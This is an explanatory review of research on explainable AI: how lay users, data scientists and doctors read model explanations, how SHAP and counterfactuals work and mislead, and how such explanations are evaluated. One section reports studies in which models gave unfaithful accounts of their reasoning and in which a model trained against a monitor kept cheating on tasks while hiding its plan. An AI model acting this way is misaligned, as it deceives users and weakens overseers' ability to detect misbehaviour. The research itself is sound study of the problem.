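Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, while Ehsan and colleagues conclude that background shapes what people see in an explanation. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies compare different things.

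Ehsan and colleagues chose two extremes, students who had taken an AI course and people who knew nothing about the subject. Most of the participants in Nimmo and colleagues' study had little experience of AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their experience above 6, and about 95% of the ratings were between 1 and 4. Because this range is so narrow, the study provides little evidence about the effect of experience.

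Neither study varied participants' roles or what was at stake for them. Everyone was a stranded explorer in one study and a moderator in the other. No one stood to lose a loan or had to defend a decision to a customer, so the results don't show whether the differences in role and stakes in the loan case change how an explanation works.

The studies also differ in what they test about personalisation. Suppose younger users score 11 on a test after seeing highlighted words and 13 after seeing similar comments, while older users score 9 and 11. Age predicts understanding, but both groups do better with similar comments, so there is no reason to give them different explanations. Tailoring to age makes sense only if the two groups do better with different explanations, or if their gains differ enough to justify the effort.

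Nimmo and colleagues showed everyone the same kind of explanation, so their study could not detect such a pattern. Ehsan and colleagues compared several explanations across two groups, and the groups ranked the last two robots in a different order on some qualities. But the study measured what people preferred, and people can prefer an explanation that does not help them.

### Data scientists who trusted the wrong charts

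The students in the robot study, who put their faith in numbers, had taken only one AI course. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examines how professional data scientists use software meant to help them understand their own models. The 11 participants, all employees of a large technology company, worked with a model trained on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Some used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so its workings can be drawn as a set of charts. The others used SHAP, a tool that takes a more complex model and divides the credit for each prediction among the pieces of information that went into it.

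Kaur and colleagues had tampered with the data to imitate common mistakes. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing entries. The charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants expressed suspicion. Another saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants noticed two or three of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

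A survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning then tested whether they would notice an explanation that was plainly wrong. For about half of them, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the labels so that the least influential information appeared most influential. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less likely than the others to rate the explanations as reasonable, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds thought the model was ready for use. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant on a chart explaining a single prediction.

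Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. These analyses were exploratory, and individuals varied a good deal. One participant with two months of experience worried about the jump in income in the late thirties, while another with four years of experience saw nothing suspicious in a manipulated explanation.

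People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less taxing. Kaur and colleagues had no lay group, so they could not test whether data scientists do better than other people. They did show that developers' training does not guarantee that they will understand explanations designed for them, and that a clearer design can help without being tailored to the individual.

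### Specialists and non-specialists with the same advice

The data scientists knew about models but had no special knowledge of the subject of the data, American incomes in 1994. In medicine, researchers can test whether domain knowledge matters by giving the same advice to doctors who know a disease well and to doctors who do not.

*ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies* reports such a comparison for diseases that damage many nerves at once. Neurologists answered questions about real cases, then could revise their answers after seeing the output of ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. Specialists in these diseases changed 9.1% of their answers, while other neurologists changed 21.8%. The non-specialists' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose from 63% to 65.4%. When the researchers also counted doctors' alternative diagnoses, accuracy rose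 from 77.5% to 81.5% for non-specialists and from 90.2% to 90.8% for specialists.

The specialists had less room to improve and more knowledge to judge the advice with, so it makes sense that they changed fewer answers. The non-specialists gained more, but their accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose by much less than might be expected from the number of answers they changed. Many of the changes must have left that diagnosis no better or made it worse. The doctors who most need the advice may also be the least able to recognise its errors.

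Other medical studies disagree about who benefits. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 34 studies that examined the doctor's expertise. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Experts found AI less helpful or trusted it less in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. The ten studies of what doctors did with the advice had mixed results. Studies also defined experts differently, some by years of practice and others by a particular specialist qualification, which may explain some of the disagreement.

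These comparisons show that domain knowledge can change how people respond to advice. They are weaker evidence about explanations, because a doctor who changes her diagnosis may be responding to the advice and ignoring the explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers have to show people the same advice with and without an explanation.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a study of 76 dermatologists. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to finding melanomas and ruling them out, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when it came with an explanation. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some people will always do worse the second time by chance, so a designer who looks for a characteristic the 20 share and tailors explanations to it, based on this one result, may be tailoring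 them to noise.

### What is worth tailoring

Some experimental evidence supports adapting explanations to people's training in AI and to their knowledge of the domain. The evidence that these differences in background affect what people think and do is stronger than the evidence that any particular explanation suits one group better.

Interviews and cases like the loan refusal give good evidence that the task matters, but none of these experiments gave participants different tasks. In the robot study, both groups had the same assignment, but the students wanted information that would help them repair the robot, while the others wanted to know that it was doing what it had announced. This suggests that people seem to bring their own purposes to an explanation.

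The case for tailoring explanations to personality is much weaker. Nimmo and colleagues argue that researchers study such traits partly because the data is easy to get. Recruitment platforms already record age and gender, and researchers can collect the rest with a short questionnaire. Traits also give them a convenient reason why a system helped only some people. Even if a trait did matter, it would be difficult to use, since people would have to answer questions about themselves before receiving an explanation, and nobody yet knows how an explanation for an older or less curious person should differ. Nimmo and colleagues think researchers should first establish the needs of larger groups, such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators.

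Some evidence points the other way. Nimmo and colleagues cite work by Takami and colleagues, who found that explanations based on personality were more effective than conventional ones in software that recommends learning materials. They also mention promising results for "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard, which they did not measure themselves. A student who uses the same tutoring program every day for a year might be willing to fill in a questionnaire about such traits, but someone who receives one loan decision probably would not, and has less to gain from it. A study of 149 people could also have missed small effects.

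Tailoring explanations to a user's AI training carries a different risk. If a company gave people the explanations they preferred, it would give the students more numbers, which they already trusted too much. Ehsan and colleagues suggest combining the formats instead. The robot would give its reason in ordinary language, with the Q-values available underneath for anyone who wanted to expand them. People could then decide how much detail they need, without the system having to guess from a profile. The numbers would still need labels and a warning about what they leave out, and the sentence would have to accurately reflect the program's decision.

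Language models make it easy to reword an explanation for every reader, as the fake-review project already does to some extent. The effort of writing different versions is therefore becoming a weaker objection to personalisation, but designers still need evidence that a given version helps the person who receives it. A good experiment would randomly give people an explanation matched to their background, one matched to somebody else's, or the best single explanation designers could produce for everyone, and then compare how well they did the task. People with matched explanations would have to do better than both other groups, because most people would otherwise get the single explanation.

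## Kinds of explanation and how users misread them

To match an explanation to its reader, designers need to know what that kind of explanation contains. The table describes four common kinds, using the refused car loan as an example.

| Kind | What goes in | What the computer works out | What the user sees | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The applicant's record, the model and a baseline for comparison | How much each piece of information moved the prediction away from the baseline | A bar chart or list of numbers | Why did I get this result? | What would happen if something changed |
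| Counterfactual | The record, the model and limits on what may change | A small change that reverses the result | A sentence or short list of changes | What would have to differ? | How much each piece of information counted, and which other changes would work |
| Similar examples | The record, a store of past cases and a measure of similarity | The past cases closest to this one | A few cases and their results | What is my case like? | Which similarities mattered to the model |
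| A language model's own account | The question and the conversation so far | A likely continuation of the text | Ordinary prose | Whatever the user asks | Any guarantee that the prose matches the computation |

### How feature attribution divides up a prediction

Feature attribution gives each feature, or piece of information about a case, a share of the responsibility for the prediction. SHAP, the software that the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread, does this with Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

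Suppose the bank's model uses only the nurse's income and her debt. It predicts a default risk of 0.30 given neither feature, 0.40 given only her income, and 0.50 given only her debt. Given both, it predicts 0.70, and the bank refuses her. Together the features add 0.40 to her predicted risk, and an explanation has to divide that increase between them.

How much a feature adds depends on the order in which the model receives the features. Her income adds 0.10 if it comes first, but 0.20 if the model already has her debt, because this model treats a low income as a bigger risk in someone who owes a lot. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order.

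| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | **0.15** | **0.25** |

For any number of features, the formula for the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction when the model has only the features in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is how much adding feature *i* to *S* changes the prediction. The sum covers every possible *S*. With two features, each fraction is ½, which gives the averages in the table. The shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline,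 here 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40.

A bar chart of these shares doesn't show some of the choices behind them. If a model needs a figure for debt, the software can't leave it out, so it usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. The shares therefore depend on which applicants it uses. The number of sets of features also doubles with every extra feature. Two features require four predictions, but 23 would require more than eight million, so software often uses only a sample of them. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) warns that two runs of approximate SHAP on the same refused applicant can pick out different features as important.

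### Why the largest share may be the wrong thing to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have produced a different result. To find one, software alters the applicant's record and reruns the model, looking for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk of 0.50 or more. The search might find that if the nurse's income had been $3,000 higher, her predicted risk would have been 0.48 and the bank would have approved the loan.

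She could not have learned this from the attribution. Debt had the larger share, so she might sensibly decide to pay off $3,000 of it, but in this model that could lower her risk only to 0.65. Her debt's share comes from comparing the predictions with and without her actual debt, and the calculation does not include a prediction for a slightly smaller debt. Another bank's model could make the same four predictions, and so give the same shares, yet approve her if she paid off $1,000.

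An attribution may not show whether a user should raise or lower a feature's value. Some models, for example, might rate both very few and very many credit cards as risky. A customer whose number of cards counts against her can't tell from an attribution chart whether to open one or close one.

Counterfactuals can also mislead readers such as the loan officer, who may mistake the change for a diagnosis. They also depend on what designers count as a small change, since the data don't determine whether $3,000 of income is more or less than two extra years in a job. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A higher income on the form would change the model's prediction, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether earning more would make the nurse more likely to repay.

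Examples of similar borrowers might help her more. If the bank showed her three past borrowers with a four-month gap in their pay, all of whom had lost their jobs and later defaulted, she would see that she did not belong with them. But the software's measure of similarity may not match anything the model relied on, and most models do not look up old cases when they make a prediction. A reader can find many resemblances among three people, most of them irrelevant. The bank would also have to remove anything that could identify the borrowers.

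### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 publications, many from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to one another. He argued that designers had relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Three of his findings are especially useful for predicting how people will read the output of explanation software.

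People's explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, even if she does not mention the alternative. The nurse is asking why the bank refused her instead of approving her. If it had approved her at a high interest rate, she might have asked why the rate was not lower. A counterfactual suits such questions if it uses the alternative that the person asking has in mind.

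Explanations are also *selected*. Any event has many causes, and people pick out one or two, often something unusual or something a person could have done differently. Selection keeps an explanation short enough to use, but it also lets whoever selects the causes hide others. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan. The bank does not mention another counterfactual, that it would have approved her if she had been a man.

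Finally, explanations are *social*. The person explaining takes account of what the listener already believes, and both follow the conventions of conversation. Miller draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that listeners assume a speaker is relevant and tells them as much as they need to know. If a friend at the bank told the nurse that another $3,000 in income would have got her the loan, she could fairly assume that income was the main problem, since otherwise the friend would have mentioned something else. A program that searches for the smallest change does not follow these conventions, so if the nurse interprets its output as she would a friend's remark, she will draw conclusions that the calculation does not support.

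### Convincing and faithful explanations

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. In an example from Martens and colleagues, an explanation cites stable employment when the model does not use it. Applicants might well believe that explanation, but they might dismiss as absurd an accurate report that the model relied on some odd combination of postcode and account age. Readers therefore cannot judge faithfulness by whether an explanation makes sense. Someone with access to the model has to change the feature in question and see whether the prediction changes.

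When a language model explains its own answer, it is harder for users to tell whether the explanation reflects how the answer was produced. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, describe a traveller, David, who tells a chatbot that he is on a budget, likes the outdoors and has a child with him. It recommends a destination, and when he asks why, it replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because of what he had said earlier. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether his preferences influenced the recommendation or whether the chatbot only used them afterwards to justify it.

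An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. The model processes these steps as it generates the rest of its text, so they can affect the answer, but the answer can also depend on factors the model never writes down.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced part of what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The description was plausible because people do add that way.

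Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

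Models could easily use those hints without writing out their reasoning. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR used hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then almost always revealed the hint. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about steps the model could not have managed without writing them down.

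Training can make this evidence less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning the plan, which made its reasoning less faithful even though it looked more acceptable.

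All of these models are now old, but in September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well an observer can use a model's reasoning to predict whether it is doing something that matters, such as cheating. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because reasoning can omit a great deal and still reveal cheating. If a leading model can get worse even by that standard, users have no reason to assume that more capable models explain themselves more truthfully.

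### Clear explanations and unsupported conclusions

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can leave people believing something false. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw predictions of a person's chronic disease risk based on measurements such as age, body mass index and blood glucose. The researchers used simple models whose workings they could verify, so that inaccurate explanations would not be the cause of any misunderstanding.

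Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false but gave too little information to judge the other, so the right response to that one was "cannot infer". For example, a feature importance chart shows how much the model relies on BMI and insulin overall, but not whether raising them would raise the predicted risk.

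| Explanation | What it showed | Correct answers on the settled statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | A map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change that would reverse one person's prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | Its equation or decision tree | 50% |

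Participants did worse on the open statements, where they could not infer the answer, for every kind of explanation. They did best on these with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that the statement was open. Across all eight statements, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times on average, although it was correct four times. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance chart, or from the model itself, were more confident than people who recognised that the statement was open.

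Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations easiest to understand are also the most misleading. The decision surface and the importance chart led to more unsupported conclusions than the counterfactual, but the statistical analysis found no clear difference between these two explanations and the model itself, which participants understood least. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, and some may have been harder than others. Participants might have answered "cannot infer" only because a counterfactual confused them, although less confident participants chose this answer only slightly more often than average.

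The study better supports a simpler conclusion, that understanding what an explanation shows does not keep people from reading too much into it. Participants who got more of the settled statements right did not do detectably better on the open ones. A designer who tests only whether users can read a chart will miss this problem.

### Correcting a misreading through conversation

A later study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), examined how people reach these conclusions and tried to correct them. The researchers first interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about Alex, a fictional applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31. The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one at a time. An ICE curve shows how Alex's score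 would change if only one feature changed.

For each explanation, the interviewees had to work out which features mattered most, whether a particular feature had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if that feature increased, and what he could change to score 50. No single explanation answers all four questions. The interviewees generally understood the information an explanation gave, but when it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed and filled the gap with their own assumptions.

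Four of the nine thought the SHAP chart showed which way each feature should move, the same mistake the nurse could make with her debt. One saw that three features had counted against Alex and reasoned, "so their values were low and we need to increase them." Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, as Grice's account of conversation would predict. All nine tried to judge importance from the ICE curves, for example by looking for the steepest one. They also assumed Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

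Xuan and colleagues call these *leaky explanations*, meaning that they hide a technical detail the reader needs to know what she can conclude from them. Whether a chart is leaky depends on the question she is using it to answer.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three on one screen, they often stuck with a favourite and ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought. The researchers then tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Misreadings often persisted, because the chatbot never told people that the explanation they had started with could not answer their question. One interviewee read about feature attribution and still preferred to judge each feature's importance from the ICE curves.

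The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot meant to fix this. A language model works out what the user wants to know and compares it with the researchers' notes on the purpose, workings and limits of the explanation on the screen. If that explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. If someone asked which ICE curve is the most important, the chatbot would explain that the curves show how the score responds to changes in a feature, not how much each feature contributed to it, and then show a SHAP chart. The language model chooses and describes the explanation, but conventional software calculates it.

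To test the Navigator, Xuan and colleagues recruited people online and analysed the answers of 316. Each person saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the explanation alone, to use a restricted chatbot that only explained what the chart could not show, or to use the full Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. In six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

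| Correct answers | Explanation alone | Chatbot that only explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, six unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE, six unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

These are large improvements, and people kept them when the chatbot was gone. Navigator users also did better on the answerable questions, so they probably hadn't just learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. With SHAP, for example, their score on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

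The cause of the improvement is less certain. Groups with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study and practised asking questions. No group in the experiment used an ordinary chatbot that supplies explanations without correcting the user, so the evidence that such a chatbot is not enough comes from the nine interviews. The test also came straight after the practice, and even Navigator users got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. Still, users of the full Navigator did better than users of the restricted chatbot, who had spent almost as long on the study. This suggests people find it easier to give up a mistaken reading when they receive the answer they were looking for.

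### When dialogue informs and when it persuades

Miller's finding that explanations are social is a good reason to let people ask questions. Mathur and Desai, who argue from scenarios and report no new data, illustrate what can go wrong otherwise. In one scenario, Margaret, who is 72, uses a health app that advises her to discuss something with her doctor. She asks why and receives an accurate list of blood pressure readings and a medication score, but it confuses her and she says nothing at her next appointment. In another, a student named Kimi gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. A human tutor would have asked what she was trying to do and discovered that she was misreading which term to isolate.

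A conversation can reveal that someone has misunderstood an explanation, which a chart cannot do. It also lets people ask for only the part of the explanation they need. But a fluent reply can make people feel they understand without improving their understanding, and experiments with conversational explanations give some reason to worry about this.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some explored the reasons for the advice on a dashboard and others through a chatbot, one version of which used a large language model. The chatbot brought limited gains in understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. People relied too heavily on the system with both, and the language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people feel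 they understand how something works until they have to explain it, but the study did not test this separately.

Text can have a similar effect without any back-and-forth. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts, once without text and once with a description by GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. With the text, participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier run with the much older GPT-4o produced similar gains. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the charts better, and Nimmo and colleagues had found that lay users' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores.

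The text also did more than explain the charts. The prompt instructed the language model to include any accuracy improvements known from the original research and to support the idea of people and AI working together. Beside a heatmap of a suspected fault on a circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' defect detection from 82% to 93%. That improvement may be a good reason to trust the system, but participants could not have learned of it from the heatmap. Some of the increase in trust may therefore have come from a favourable report about the technology.

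The evidence supports using conversation to find and correct particular misunderstandings. There is much weaker evidence that conversation is generally better than charts, since people can come away more trusting whether or not they have learned anything. Unlike most chatbots, the Navigator sometimes tells users that the conclusion they want does not follow. It also keeps the original chart on the screen so that users can check the correction against it.

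This approach requires someone to write notes on every explanation method the chatbot uses. This is feasible for SHAP and ICE, because the researchers know exactly what the software calculates. Nobody could yet write equally reliable notes for David's travel assistant. Its designers could warn him that the reasons it gives may not be the real ones, but they could not direct him to a better explanation of why it chose that destination.

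## Measuring whether an explanation works

Truss and colleagues' participants felt they understood charts better with accompanying text, but nobody tested whether they did. To test whether an explanation works, researchers have to choose the participants, the tasks and the measures. These choices matter because an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, even with the same participants.

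### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations into three levels.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests real users on a real task. A bank might give its loan officers old applications with known outcomes and compare their decisions with and without explanations. This level is the most demanding to run, because experts have little time and the experiment has to resemble their work. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shorter version of the task if it makes experts easier to recruit. They also want researchers to compare the software's explanations with ones people have written for the same purpose. A good result is strong evidence that an explanation helps loan officers decide, but not that it would help a developer find a fault.

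*Human-grounded evaluation* tests people, often non-experts, on a simplified task. Online participants might read an applicant's record and an explanation, then guess whether the model approved the loan. Such studies are cheaper, can include many more people, and suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when they have little time. To apply the results to loan officers, researchers have to assume that the simplified task keeps the important features of the real one.

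*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. Software scores explanations on a formal property, such as how few features they mention. This takes little effort, but shorter explanations are an improvement only if people do better with them, and researchers have to test that first. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend this level mainly for kinds of model that researchers have already tested with people. They also allow it for methods at an early stage and where experiments on people would be unethical. Most tests of faithfulness are functionally grounded too, since they compare an explanation with the model and don't need a reader.

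The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful only if their results predict what happens in real use. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and people's performance in the cells. Patterns in the table might show which tasks need similar explanations. But filling even one cell would require an application-grounded study, so the table would take a lot of work to build.

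### What researchers measure

Researchers can evaluate an explanation subjectively, by asking people what they think of it, or objectively, by recording what people can do with it. In the table, satisfaction and perceived understanding are subjective measures and the rest are objective.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate how clear, useful or complete the explanation is | Whether they learned anything from it |
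| Perceived understanding | Participants rate how well they understand the system | Misreadings they are unaware of |
| Tested understanding | Participants answer questions that have known answers | Whether they would use this knowledge during real work |
| Simulatability | Participants predict the model's output for a particular case | Whether they can tell that the output is wrong |
| Error detection | Researchers include cases the model gets wrong and count how many participants catch | Whether participants also reject outputs that are right |
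| Task performance | Researchers count correct decisions or time the work | Why performance changed, and rare errors that barely affect the average |

Hoffman and colleagues, who wrote the playbook for developers, also proposed a set of measures for explainable systems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists its main parts as the goodness of the explanation and the user's satisfaction, mental model and performance. Researchers still use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire, but a high satisfaction score does not replace the other measures. Shared scales help because studies with similar goals often measure different things, as Ma (2024) complains in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

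*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to raise perceived understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

Guessing the model's output is a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the real task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether a proxy task and a real decision would favour the same explanation.

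Their experiments used 24 photographs of meals and an AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers scripted the AI's answers and made a quarter of them wrong. The AI explained its answers either by showing four meals it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake. For example, the AI compared churros and chocolate to sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

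In the proxy task, 183 people recruited online saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, which consisted of similar meals for half of the photographs and ingredients for the other half. Another 19 saw only the recommendations, and 18 had no AI.

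| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred the AI with this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Own decision: preferred the AI with this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. The second group also trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but they caught more of its mistakes when it showed similar meals. Neither their preference nor their trust was a good guide to which explanation helped them when the AI was wrong.

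Overall accuracy would not have revealed this either, because it did not differ detectably between the two explanations. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, so a 15-point advantage on those meals raises the average by less than four points. The 3-point difference in the opposite direction on the other meals could easily be chance, but it cancels more than two of those points. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps people notice the AI's mistakes have to analyse those cases separately.

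Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but not to make their own decision. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient explanations more demanding. The researchers suspect that people making their own decisions avoided this work and accepted the recommendation, and may even have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

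In a small follow-up, eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud. Unexpectedly, eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk may have made them examine the explanations more carefully. If so, a think-aloud study can change the behaviour that researchers want to observe, though these participants may also differ from online workers.

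The team repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. They compared only two explanations on one task, so the work shows that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but not how often they do.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict what a model will do also notice when it goes wrong, using apartment prices in New York. Every participant who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The model used either all eight facts or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants could see how the model calculated the price, which was a weighted sum in which each bathroom added $350,000. For others, the model was a black box.

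The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups of about 250, one for each of the four versions and one without a model. They practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual, and the model overpriced both. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had a single bedroom and three bathrooms.

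People who could see how the model calculated its output from two facts were the best at predicting that output. For ordinary apartments, however, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people given a black-box model that used eight facts. On average, everyone would have done better by accepting the predictions.

Seeing the calculation did harm on the three-bathroom apartment, where people who could see it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The result was less clear for the two-bathroom apartment. Seeing the calculation made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the model, but their estimates were further from the actual selling price. People without any model priced that apartment more accurately than people who had one.

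A second experiment closely reproduced these results with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York's had confused people. People who saw the calculation had probably been too absorbed in the numbers to notice that one bedroom with three bathrooms is a strange layout. Two more experiments support this explanation. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could then see its calculation corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note marked an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared. The eight-fact calculation was also the hardest version to predict, so making a model transparent does not always make it easier to simulate.

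The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance in who took part. But the evidence about mistakes comes from two apartments, both with too many bathrooms, and recruiting more participants would not show how people handle other kinds of error. The participants were also lay people, and an estate agent might have spotted the extra bathrooms at once.

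### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Both experiments produced results that the researchers would not have predicted by intuition, which is a good reason to test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many explainable AI papers report such tests.

The researchers worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research publications, for papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Leaving out reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English, they found 18,254. A second search narrowed these to 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people read and scored each of the 253. They discarded 16 as off topic and found a study with people in 128 of the remaining 237, or 54%.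 Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The search terms paired words like "human" or "user" with words like "test", "trial" or "feedback", but did not include "study". A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" or its "participants" would have counted as having no human evaluation. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery, which may not require testing with users. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the figure would be only 7%. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, by Nauta and colleagues, found that one in five tested explanations with users. The proportion depends on which papers one counts, but on either count most explanation methods appear without evidence that they help anyone.

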